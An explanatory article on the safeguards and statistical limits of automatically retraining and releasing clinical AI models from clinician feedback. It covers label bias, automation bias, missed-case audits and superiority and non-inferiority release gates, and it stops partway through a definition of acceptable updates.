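# Automatically updating a deployed clinical AI model from clinician feedback when its test scores improve: safeguards and limits

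## How the update loop works and what it assumes

A clinical AI model is software that takes in patient data, such as an X-ray or a triage note, and returns something a clinician can act on, such as a warning flag, a risk score, or an outline drawn around a bleed. Makers have usually frozen these models before selling them, but some developers and hospitals now collect what clinicians do with the model's outputs, retrain the model on that record, and deploy the new version if it scores better than the old one on cases kept out of training. This process forms a loop because clinicians then correct the new version's outputs in the next round.

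The loop assumes that if a new version does better on the held-out cases, it is safer to use on patients. This assumption is often reasonable, but it depends on several claims about labels, statistics and patients, any of which can be false even when the score rises.

### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical model reads chest X-rays and flags pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that makes the lung collapse. Its maker retrains it once a month. The version now in clinical use is the deployed model, and a retrained version that might replace it is a candidate.

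Each cycle of the loop begins when the model gives an X-ray a score between 0 and 1. The software flags the X-ray if the score passes a fixed threshold. A radiologist then reads the image and responds. Clinician feedback is any user response to an output that can be used as training data: accepting, rejecting, correcting, editing or rating the output.

Systems differ in how much of this they capture. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, radiologists could click agree or disagree at their workstations, and their answers went to the developer. Clicking "disagree" records an objection but not where on the image the problem lies. Dikici, Bigelow and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating AI into radiology workflow*, designed a more detailed version at Ohio State University for a model that detects brain metastases. Radiologists could add, edit or delete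 the model's marks on a scan, and a separate database stored the result.

Next, somebody has to turn the responses into labelled cases, which are images paired with an answer. A rejected flag might become "no pneumothorax". The maker also decides which responses to keep. *Hybrid intelligence in medical image segmentation* describes a model that draws outlines on medical images. A clinician's corrected outline joins the retraining set only when it differs from the model's by more than a set amount, for instance when their overlap, measured from 0 to 1, is below 0.94. Such a rule collects the model's failures and leaves out the cases it handled well.

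The maker then retrains the model on the old and new cases together. The glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, distinguishes three kinds of data used from this point on. Training data build the model, tuning data help the maker choose among a small number of trained versions, and test data, which the maker keeps out of training, show how well the finished model performs. Machine-learning researchers often call tuning data "validation data", which causes confusion because in medicine a validated device is one that has passed its tests.

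The held-out test set is a body of test data that the maker uses only to compare versions. For the pneumothorax model it holds 2,000 X-rays, 200 with a pneumothorax and 1,800 normal. Each carries an answer from the reference standard, the best available way of establishing what was really there. The deployed model does as follows:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 174 | 26 | 200 |
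| Normal | 198 | 1,602 | 1,800 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 174 of 200, or 87%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag, here 1,602 of 1,800, or 89%. The deployed model therefore misses 26 collapsed lungs and raises 198 false alarms. Both percentages depend on the threshold for flagging a case. With a lower threshold, the model generally catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms.

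The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates of disease, and a model can rank patients well but still be badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them have the disease.

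Last comes the gate, the rule that decides from test results whether the candidate may replace the deployed model. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, writes the simplest gate as a subtraction. With M standing for the chosen metric, measured on the same held-out cases for both models:

Δ = M(candidate) − M(deployed)

The maker accepts the candidate whenever Δ is above zero. If M is sensitivity, a candidate that finds 175 pneumothoraces replaces a deployed model that finds 174. If the candidate finds 174 or fewer, the maker keeps the deployed model and waits for next month's feedback. Across five collections of datasets, Sunaryono found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates this rule accepted brought no improvement on fresh data.

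A gate can also use a fixed threshold. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes small programs to reproduce the values that clinicians have corrected. When there are at least six distinct values, the system withholds 30% of them and keeps a program only if it agrees with at least 90% of the withheld values and at least 90% of the rest. Some look-up rules have no unseen values to check against, so the system instead requires 95% agreement with the values the program was fitted to, which is a much weaker test than the higher percentage suggests. The experiment used reference answers in place of clinicians' corrections, so it tested the mechanism on cleaner feedback than a clinic would supply.

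*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop that ran in Oslo for three months in 2024. Radiologists marked false alarms, missed bleeds and poor outlines on incoming head scans. The team retrained the model and used a hold-out set of 220 scans to choose between versions. On a second set, drawn from the live period, sensitivity rose from 79.2% in the first version to 83.1% in the second and 90.3% in the third.

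Only the last of those steps used clinician feedback. The second version improved with public and older hospital data, while the third added 40 bleeds that radiologists had annotated on the platform. The third version found about 11 more of the 154 test bleeds than the second, a large gain from 40 cases. However, 154 is also the number of bleeds that radiology reports confirmed over the whole study period, and the 40 training cases came from the same platform during the live evaluation. Any overlap between the training and test cases would inflate the third version's score. Both test sets also used the same 150 bleed-free scans. Radiologists received every clear result with a notice in Norwegian that the tool was not approved for clinical use.

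### What "automatic" covers

In such a system, "automatic" can refer to retraining, evaluation or release. Retraining is automatic when a server starts a training run on a schedule. Evaluation is automatic when software scores the candidate and applies the gate. Release is automatic when a candidate that passes goes into clinical use without a person deciding to release it.

A system can automate feedback collection and installation without testing the updated model. In the Ohio State design, a training server collects new scans and annotations at set intervals, and the published steps include no test between retraining the model and installing the update. The evidence for the design came from a simulation in which false marks per patient fell from 14.2 to 9.12, at 90% sensitivity, as the number of annotated scans grew from 93 to 217. The simulation showed that more data helped that model,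 but not how the loop would behave without supervision. Dikici and colleagues themselves warned against assuming that a feedback architecture alone would ensure success.

The steps also differ in risk. A training run that releases nothing cannot hurt a patient. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the FDA separated "learning", in which an algorithm works out how to change, from the "update", when the new version goes into use. In an appendix, it asked makers for separate procedures on retraining, performance evaluation and updates. Automatic evaluation falls somewhere between learning and updating in risk. Software can calculate the scores, but people chose the metric, the test set and the size of gain that counts, and may have done so long ago.

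How often the model changes also matters. The FDA defines a locked model as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. *AI in imaging* calls the usual way of making one "train-then-validate", in which developers build the software, freeze it, test it and submit it to the regulator. The pneumothorax model is updated in batches, so it is also locked between releases. A test can serve as a gate only because the version tested is the one that reads the next month's X-rays.

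A model that learns after every case loses that advantage, because its test score applies to a version that has already been replaced when the next patient arrives. Few clinical systems update that often, but some come close. *Adaptive Gait Biofeedback With Participant-Held-Out Modeling and Participant-Specific Updating* (2026) describes a walking aid for people with chronic ankle instability that adjusted its model to the individual after a failed session, 27 times across seven participants. On the next session's recordings, the updated models were better at detecting bad gait but worse at recognizing good gait, and it remained uncertain whether they were better overall.

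*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) outlines a more ambitious proposal, in which kidney-care software would refine its behaviour using clinicians' overrides and patients' outcomes. The proposal is a roadmap, and no working system has been built from it yet.

### Why anyone wants the loop

One reason to update a deployed model is that patients and clinical practice keep changing. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, expected periodic retraining to be necessary for this reason. Sometimes the change is a new product. White, Demirer and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists*, built a chest X-ray model at the Mayo Clinic to recognise nine types of small electronic implant before a patient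 goes into an MRI scanner. Three newer types appeared during the trial, and the team had to retrain the model to recognise all twelve.

A deployed model can lose accuracy gradually. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated this by running five years of visits to Perth Children's Hospital through a model that predicts which children will need a bed. Without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it ended at 0.838. The calibration of the model without retraining worsened more than its AUC, and the average error in its forecast of daily admissions rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024. Monthly retraining did nearly as well as weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing.

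This is good evidence for retraining but weaker evidence for retraining on clinician feedback, because the Perth model learns from whether the child was admitted, which the hospital records anyway. A pneumothorax model has no such routinely recorded outcome, so it has to learn from radiologists' judgments of its flags.

Not every model gets worse with age. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model that was never retrained averaged an AUC of 0.875 over six years, slightly above the 0.860 of its training period, although its bed forecasts did go wrong. Retraining every six months brought the AUC to 0.893. *High Time for Pathology AI* says performance may or may not decline as a model ages. It cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but cautions that this figure spans several fields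 and does not predict how many pathology tools will decline. It advises finding out why performance dropped before deciding to retrain. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, support for automated retraining comes largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic-data studies, so there is little evidence from live use.

The other reason is that reviewing each change takes time. The FDA first discussed this problem at length for learning software in its 2019 discussion paper. Under the agency's existing guidance, a maker had to submit a software change for review before release if it significantly affected the device's performance, and the FDA expected this to cover retraining on new data in many cases. A monthly update designed to improve performance would meet that condition perhaps twelve times a year. The agency conceded that its traditional approach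 "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". The paper was a non-binding request for comment, but FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps its main idea, that a maker could get a plan for future changes authorised in advance.

### The inference, premise by premise

Fast updates are useful only if the release test approves the right versions. *Validation is not enough* describes a widespread habit in clinical AI. Developers summarize a model's results on past data in a few overall figures, and others then treat those figures as evidence that the model will stay reliable in use. An update loop repeats this inference every month, and if release is automatic, nobody checks whether it holds for the new version.

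Suppose that a candidate for the pneumothorax model beats the deployed model on the 2,000 held-out X-rays. To conclude that it is safer for patients, one has to accept all of the following:

1. The labels are true. The answers that the maker took from clinicians' feedback, and the answers in the test set, match what was really in the patients' chests.
2. The measured gain is not chance. Another 2,000 X-rays of the same kind would show it too.
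3. The test cases are still independent. No candidate has trained on them, and months of comparisons on the same images have not led the maker towards versions that happen to suit them.
4. The metric tracks clinical value. A higher figure goes with better care.
5. No important group loses. The overall gain does not conceal new errors among, say, children or patients in intensive care.
6. Future patients resemble the tested ones, closely enough that the result carries over to the people whose X-rays the candidate will read after release.

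## Whether clinician feedback is a true label

The first premise is that the labels are true. Clinician feedback records only what a radiologist did after seeing the model's output. To turn that into a label, the maker has to assume something about the radiologist's reasons, which is safer for some kinds of feedback than for others.

### What each kind of feedback is evidence of

Acceptance is the weakest evidence from clinicians that a model's output was correct. A radiologist who clicks "agree" may have found the collapsed lung independently, glanced at the marked spot and deferred to the model, or just wanted to close the window. If the software also counts an output as accepted whenever nobody objects, the label may show only that someone opened the X-ray.

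An override shows that the radiologist did not want the output, which can happen even when the output is right. Suppose the model flags a pneumothorax in a patient who already has a chest drain to treat it. The radiologist rejects the flag because the ward team already knows about the pneumothorax. If the software records that rejection as "no pneumothorax", the label is false. A busy radiologist might also reject a flag just to get rid of it.

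Ratings have the same problem, and they also don't supply the right answer. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 140 negative ratings by reason, and 38 were given because the output was unclear, wordy or slow.

A corrected label is better evidence, because the clinician has taken the trouble to give an answer. It is still one person's opinion, usually formed from the same image. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) calls updating a model on single, possibly mistaken corrections a structural hazard, because the effects can spread beyond the part of the image the clinician edited.

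A label can also be false because the software infers the diagnosis from what the clinician did next instead of asking for it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw misleading AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Software that inferred the diagnosis from that change would have recorded a false label, even though the radiologist's own diagnosis was correct.

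Edited text is the hardest kind of feedback to interpret. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used a commercial tool that drafts notes from recorded visits. Some edits fixed plain errors, such as a draft that gave a spouse's transplant history to the patient. In other edits, which had little to do with accuracy, clinicians added detail that insurers require for billing, shortened the prose, or wrote "low suspicion for lupus" in place of "it's not lupus" as legal protection. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 talked about protecting the accuracy of the record, 25 about coding, legal and evidentiary requirements, and 26 about making notes more professional and quicker to review. These figures count clinicians, not edits, so they don't show what share of edits fixed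 an error. But a maker who treats every edit as a correction will also train the model on billing rules and style preferences.

### Misses that nobody reports

Feedback also comes from a skewed sample of cases. Suppose next month's X-rays have the same mix as the held-out test set. If radiologists respond only to flags, the maker learns that 174 flags were right and 198 were false alarms. It cannot work out the model's sensitivity, because the 26 missed pneumothoraces are among the 1,628 cleared X-rays.

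Radiologists still read those X-rays for their own reports. But a cleared X-ray has no mark to click on, so a miss enters the feedback only if the radiologist sees the pneumothorax and takes the time to record that the model missed it. Makers can invite radiologists to report misses, as the team behind the Oslo brain-bleed model did, but this adds only the misses that radiologists catch, not those they also overlook.

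The gap also affects training. A month of feedback on flagged cases alone contains 198 false alarms and no misses. A candidate trained on that feedback will probably flag fewer cases. Its misses might rise, but the next month's feedback would show only the fall in false alarms. Letting clinicians choose which cases to review can skew agreement rates in the same way. In the PACS-AI deployment, clinicians looked more often at flagged and discordant cases, and Kadoury and colleagues warn that agreement there is not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

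### Readers who have already seen the answer

Clinicians usually see the model's answer when they give feedback, which can expose them to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and gave every one a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The screen showed a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

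| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate what happens in a working hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and that the results cannot be applied directly to practice. The radiologists also never read without suggestions, a limitation Diagnostic Imaging reported. The experiment therefore compares good advice with bad, and does not show how the same readers would have done with none.

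*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The study was a small pilot, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers as urging caution in interpreting it. The unaided reading always came first, so some of the change could come from seeing the cases twice.

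If that pattern holds for chest X-rays, radiologists who would have caught about 18 of the deployed model's 26 misses unaided would catch about 10 after seeing the model's negative results. Feedback would then also be least reliable on the cases where it is scarcest.

False alarms seem to mislead mainly junior readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues from other groups' studies that junior doctors are helped most by correct alerts and harmed most by wrong ones.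 A maker could therefore give senior clinicians' feedback more weight. That might deal with many wrongly accepted false alarms, but the readers whose sensitivity fell to 39% were also senior.

If the software stores only a clinician's final answer, that answer can reflect the AI's suggestion even when the clinician looked at the image first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. Readers followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct first impression for it in 61 of 180 when they saw it after their own reading. Both figures fell by about half when readers were also shown heatmaps of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, but the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds,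 and readers may have learned from the earlier ones.

Other evidence is more favorable to clinician feedback. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when a mistaken first opinion came from an AI rather than a human. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who changed a category after seeing AI output said they sometimes did so because the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes simply because they trusted it more than themselves. In the Milan experiment, accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and its heatmaps.

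A label made with the model's help can be more accurate on average than one made without it, but it is still a poor label for testing the model. Its remaining errors tend to be the model's own, and the test counts any mistake shared by the label and the output as a success.

### Experts who disagree

Clinicians may disagree with each other even when they have not seen the model's output. In a 2026 audit, Misrai and colleagues had three academic urologists use the same transcripts and guidelines to assess flags that an AI auditor had raised on 124 urology consultations. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the urologists reached only "slight to fair" agreement on which flags were meaningful. Those words usually mean a score of up to about 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The auditor's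 measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist served as the reference.

Whether a flag is meaningful is a more subjective judgment than whether there is air around a lung. Abou Mrad and colleagues separate questions with a factual answer, where disagreement means somebody is wrong, from questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ. For factual questions, they recommend settling the disagreement and testing against the settled answer. For the others, they recommend keeping the range of opinions and reporting where the software falls within it. Whether a patient has a pneumothorax is a factual question, but radiologists can still disagree about a thin rim of air on a poor bedside X-ray.

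A clinician's seniority does not guarantee a true label either. A single radiologist with 37 years' experience labeled the training data for the Mayo Clinic implant model. That is defensible for identifying a device's manufacturer, which has one correct answer, but less so for judging a faint line at the edge of a lung. Çetin and Danış (2026), in *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, had three emergency physicians independently apply a ten-item checklist to 117 patients, and treated the senior physician's answers as a comparison rather than as the truth. They measured agreement on each item, which lets a team find and rewrite the questions that cause disagreement.

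If the gate accepts any gain in test score, one disputed image can decide whether an update is released. When the candidate and the deployed model differ on only one image, and one radiologist would call it abnormal and another normal, the release depends on which of them labeled it.

### How false labels mislead the gate

Suppose radiologists review 1,000 X-rays, of which the deployed model classified 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. They correct 60 of the errors and accept the other 40. The maker uses all 1,000 responses as labels for a test set. A candidate model correctly classifies the same 900 X-rays, the 40 whose errors the radiologists accepted, and 10 of the 60 whose errors they corrected.

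| X-rays | Number | Label from feedback | Deployed model right | Candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output, accepted | 900 | True | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong output, corrected | 60 | True | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong output, accepted | 40 | False | 0 | 40 |
| **True accuracy** | 1,000 | | **90%** | **95%** |
| **Accuracy against the feedback labels** | 1,000 | | **94%** | **91%** |

The deployed model scores 94% because the test counts as correct the 40 errors that radiologists accepted. The candidate answers correctly on the same 40 X-rays, but the test marks those answers wrong because they contradict the labels. The gate calculates 91 − 94 = −3 points and rejects a model that is actually 5 points better.

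The effect can be written as a general rule. Let *c* be the number of corrected errors that a candidate puts right, *a* the number of accepted errors that it puts right, and *n* the number of new errors that it makes on X-rays the deployed model got right. Then:

True change = *c* + *a* − *n*

Measured change = *c* − *a* − *n*

Each time the candidate fixes an accepted error, its score falls by one correct answer when it should rise by one. Another model that fixed 10 corrected errors and nothing else would score 95% with a true accuracy of 91%, so the gate would select it over the candidate, whose true accuracy is 95%.

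Under these assumptions the gate is too strict but never too lenient, because the measured change cannot exceed the true one. This holds only if every correction is right. Suppose radiologists also reject 20 of the 900 correct outputs, perhaps flags on patients who already have chest drains, and a new candidate differs from the deployed model only in repeating those 20 false labels. The deployed model now scores 92% and the candidate 94%, so the gate releases the candidate even though true accuracy falls from 90% to 88%.

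A loop that trains on the same feedback is more likely to produce this last kind of candidate than the 95% one. Its training data include the 40 accepted errors as correct answers and the 20 mistaken rejections as corrections, and retraining on each new model's output can make the problem worse. The 95% candidate would more plausibly come from training on independently labelled data.

The 40% acceptance rate is an assumption. The Milan radiologists followed altered advice at a similar rate, about one case in three, but the errors in that advice were deliberately plausible and much more common than a deployed system's would be. A maker can find its own rate only by relabelling a sample of accepted cases.

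### Better labels and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to have clinicians label cases without seeing the model's output. The software could record a clinician's first impression before revealing the model's answer. This works less well for a pneumothorax flag, which is often meant to move an urgent X-ray up the queue and cannot do so if it stays hidden until somebody has read the image. For such a model, it is safer to take X-rays from the archive later and give them to readers who see neither the flag nor the original response. This requires a second reading of each image, and unaided readers also make mistakes.

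That is why test sets often use several readers. Usually two people label each case independently, and a third adjudicates where they differ. If they differ on 5% of the 2,000 test images, that makes 4,100 readings, or about 68 hours at a minute each. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a model for diabetic eye disease whose developers tested it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists per image. Seven readings of every X-ray here would take more than 230 hours.

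Time limits how much checking teams do. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, two audiologists checked an AI judge's grades by giving their own marks, without seeing the judge's grades, the names of the models or each other's marks. They had time for only 50 of the 804 evaluations. An AI judge could label far more cases for less money, but its labels need checking against clinicians' labels in the same way.

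Adjudication covers only cases where readers disagree. Two radiologists can miss the same sliver of air, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend also reviewing a random sample of agreements. A CT scan would settle many of these cases, but doctors order CT mostly when they already suspect something, so checking would again be selective. In the British mammography readers' test set, the correct answers came from biopsy results or three years of follow-up. That is strong evidence, but waiting three years would be too slow for a model that changes every month.

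To find hidden misses, the maker has to audit cleared X-rays at random. In the mix above, 26 of 1,628 cleared X-rays (1.6%) contain a pneumothorax. An audit of 100 would find one or two on average, and about one in five such audits would find none. Finding ten would take about 630 cleared X-rays. If 1% of all the X-rays showed a pneumothorax instead of 10%, finding ten would take about 6,800, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Auditing only X-rays that the model scored just below its threshold would find misses faster, but it would not show how common misses are overall, and it would not find the model's most confident ones.

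Auditors also need some protection from their own expectations. To estimate how many of 618 panel-confirmed errors in AI-drafted notes were real, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had a physician co-author review 21 of them mixed with 9 decoys that the panel had rejected. The physician did not know which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21. This method takes little work, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the share upheld runs from 77% to 99%, and the result depends on one person's judgment.

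Corrections meant for training can be checked less strictly. Zhu's untested proposal is to apply a correction to later cases only if other readers make the same correction. This would remove many idiosyncratic edits, but every correction would need a second opinion. It might also discard correct answers on difficult images, where readers agree least and the model may most need correction.

The test set needs stricter rules, and the simplest is never to label it from feedback. If independent readers label the 1,000 X-rays in the example correctly, the deployed model scores 90%, the candidate scores 95%, and the gate accepts the candidate. Feedback can still be used for training. False labels there may produce a poor candidate and waste a month's retraining, but they no longer distort the score used to decide whether to release it. The maker has to pay for independent labels each time it adds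 test cases, so it will be tempted to save money by using the feedback it already has.

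## What counts as an improvement

Even if every label in the test set is correct, a candidate can score higher than the deployed model by chance. The 200 pneumothoraces in the held-out test set are a small sample of those the model will be used on, and both models would score slightly differently on another 200. The second premise is that the candidate would still score higher on a different sample.

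### Fourteen gained, twelve lost

Suppose this month's candidate finds 176 of the 200 pneumothoraces, two more than the deployed model. Its sensitivity is 88% instead of 87%, so a gate that requires only a higher score releases it. But the two models do not miss the same X-rays:

| | Candidate flags | Candidate misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model flags | 162 | 12 | 174 |
| Deployed model misses | 14 | 12 | 26 |
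| **Total** | 176 | 24 | 200 |

Only the 26 X-rays that one model flags and the other misses can show which model is better. The candidate flags 14 of these and misses 12. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance that at least 14 would favour the candidate would be 0.42. This is the one-sided p-value of McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same cases. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. To reach that with 26 disagreements, the candidate would have to flag at least 18, bringing its total to at least 184 pneumothoraces.

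The figure of 0.42 is also the probability that this gate would pass a candidate that is only as good as the deployed model. To pass, a candidate must be right on at least 14 of the 26 X-rays where the two models disagree, a net gain of two. If all twelve candidates in a year were only as good as the deployed model, the gate would release about five of them as improvements. The pass rate is a little under half only because a 13–13 tie fails. With a finer-grained metric such as AUC, ties are rare and the rate is close to half. A candidate whose true sensitivity is one point lower than the deployed model's would still pass about three times in ten.

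The 95% confidence interval for the one-point gain runs from about −4 to +6 points. If the candidate really were one point better, and the models disagreed as often as they do here, the maker would need about 8,000 pneumothorax cases to have an 80% chance of confirming the gain. At the current proportion of pneumothorax cases, that would require a test set of about 80,000 X-rays.

Small gains were the least reliable in the experiments by Sunaryono. Of the accepted updates that had gained half a point or less, between 38% and 64% brought no improvement on fresh data, compared with at most 4% of those that had gained more than two points. This was partly due to chance and partly due to selection. In most of the experiments, the program picked the best of 173 configurations and then judged it on the same data, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

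A significance test does not remove that second problem, because it assumes that the maker chose the candidate before seeing the scores. On 11 new datasets, 12.0% of the updates that passed a McNemar test were false improvements, compared with 19.1% of those that passed the simple rule. Sunaryono's own gate, BRIDGE, splits the labelled cases into three parts, chooses a candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples. In every collection, at most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements.

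This strictness also blocked many good updates. On the 11 new datasets, BRIDGE accepted about 25 worthwhile updates (those gaining more than half a point) per 100 decisions, compared with about 60 for the simple rule. The clinical evidence for BRIDGE is also limited. In 12 retrospective clinical tasks, a fifth of the updates accepted by the simple rule were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 accepted by BRIDGE. But all of the simple rule's errors came from two families of US health surveys, and the difference was not statistically significant across the six independent data sources (p = 0.17).

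### Better, or no worse

Requiring proof of a gain in sensitivity would also block updates meant to improve something else. An update might halve false alarms, for example, and leave sensitivity unchanged. The maker would then need to show that sensitivity has not fallen by much, which requires a different test.

Let Δ be the measured difference between the candidate and the deployed model, and SE its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in Δ. A one-sided test at the 5% level compares the lower end of the plausible range with a limit:

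Superiority: Δ − 1.645 × SE > 0

Non-inferiority: Δ − 1.645 × SE > −ε

Here ε is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss a candidate can have and still be accepted. In the example, Δ is 1 point and SE is about 2.5 points, so the lower end is −3.2 points. This is enough evidence to conclude that the candidate is no more than 5 points worse, but not that it is no more than 2 points worse or that it is better.

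The size of ε is a clinical question. A margin of 5 points allows the model to miss 10 more collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) in every 200, which many radiologists would find hard to defend. But a tight margin requires a lot of test data. To give a candidate exactly as good as the deployed model an 80% chance of passing, the maker would need about 320 pneumothoraces with a 5-point margin and about 2,000 with a 2-point margin. With the 200 it has, such a candidate would pass at the 5-point margin only about 60% of the time. A maker with a small test set will therefore be tempted to choose a loose margin.

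A different shortcut is to release any candidate whose score has not fallen significantly. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show why this is dangerous. They take a candidate that is truly 20 points worse, with a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. Under the same assumptions, three rules that sound alike behave very differently:

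| Rule | Release if | Chance of releasing the bad candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss is within the margin | Δ ≥ −ε | 6.7% |
| No detected harm | Δ + 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε | 55.8% |
| Non-inferiority | Δ − 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε | 0.08% |

The "no detected harm" rule becomes easier to pass as the test gets worse, because a small or noisy test rarely detects a difference. In the pneumothorax example, suppose a candidate found 11 collapsed lungs that the deployed model missed, but missed 15 that the deployed model found. It would find four fewer overall, but the fall is not statistically significant (p = 0.28), so this rule would allow its release even with a margin of zero.

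Zhang and colleagues also simulated a candidate whose true loss was 2.2 points, just over the 2-point margin. With 512 test cases, the "no detected harm" rule released it in 92.7% of trials, and an exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.9%. They then checked 32 separate slices of the data, only one of which had got worse. Correcting for 32 tests made harm even harder to detect, and the "no detected harm" rule released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test.

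### Several metrics at once

An update can pass a gate that checks only one metric while making another worse. For example, the maker could lower the model's threshold to pass a gate that checks only sensitivity. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a similar failure in a self-updating AI agent that analyses bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug deliver the same dose to the body. The agent was supposed to declare equivalence wrongly no more than 5% of the time. A gate that required only improvement released versions over that limit in every run, with error rates as high as 9.8%. A gate that tested the error rate itself released none in 20 runs.

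Requiring superiority on every metric would avoid this, but it would reject a candidate model that halves false alarms without changing sensitivity. The usual compromise, borrowed from drug trials, is to require non-inferiority on every metric and superiority on at least one.

Under this rule, the maker can run each non-inferiority test at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, because a candidate must pass all of them. A candidate whose sensitivity is truly too low has at most a 5% chance of passing the sensitivity test, and having to pass other tests as well can't raise its chance of getting through. The superiority tests do need a correction, because passing any one is enough. With two independent metrics, a candidate that is equal on both has nearly a 10% chance of appearing superior on at least one, so the maker needs to test each at a stricter level.

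Adding metrics also makes a good candidate more likely to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they trained small networks to read handwritten digits and required non-inferiority on each of the ten digits, with only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Their gate kept the old model in every run, including a second set in which further training had raised average accuracy.

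### Better than which version?

The rules so far compare one candidate with one deployed model. When updates repeat, each released candidate becomes the deployed model for the next comparison, so small permitted losses can add up.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied what happens over a long series of updates. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper had not specified statistical rules for approving them. Feng and colleagues compared several possible rules. They began with a definition of an acceptable update. Let mₖ(f) be the true value of metric k for model f. Replacing f with g is acceptable if

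mₖ(g) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every metric k, and

mₖ(g) > mₖ(f) for at least one metric.

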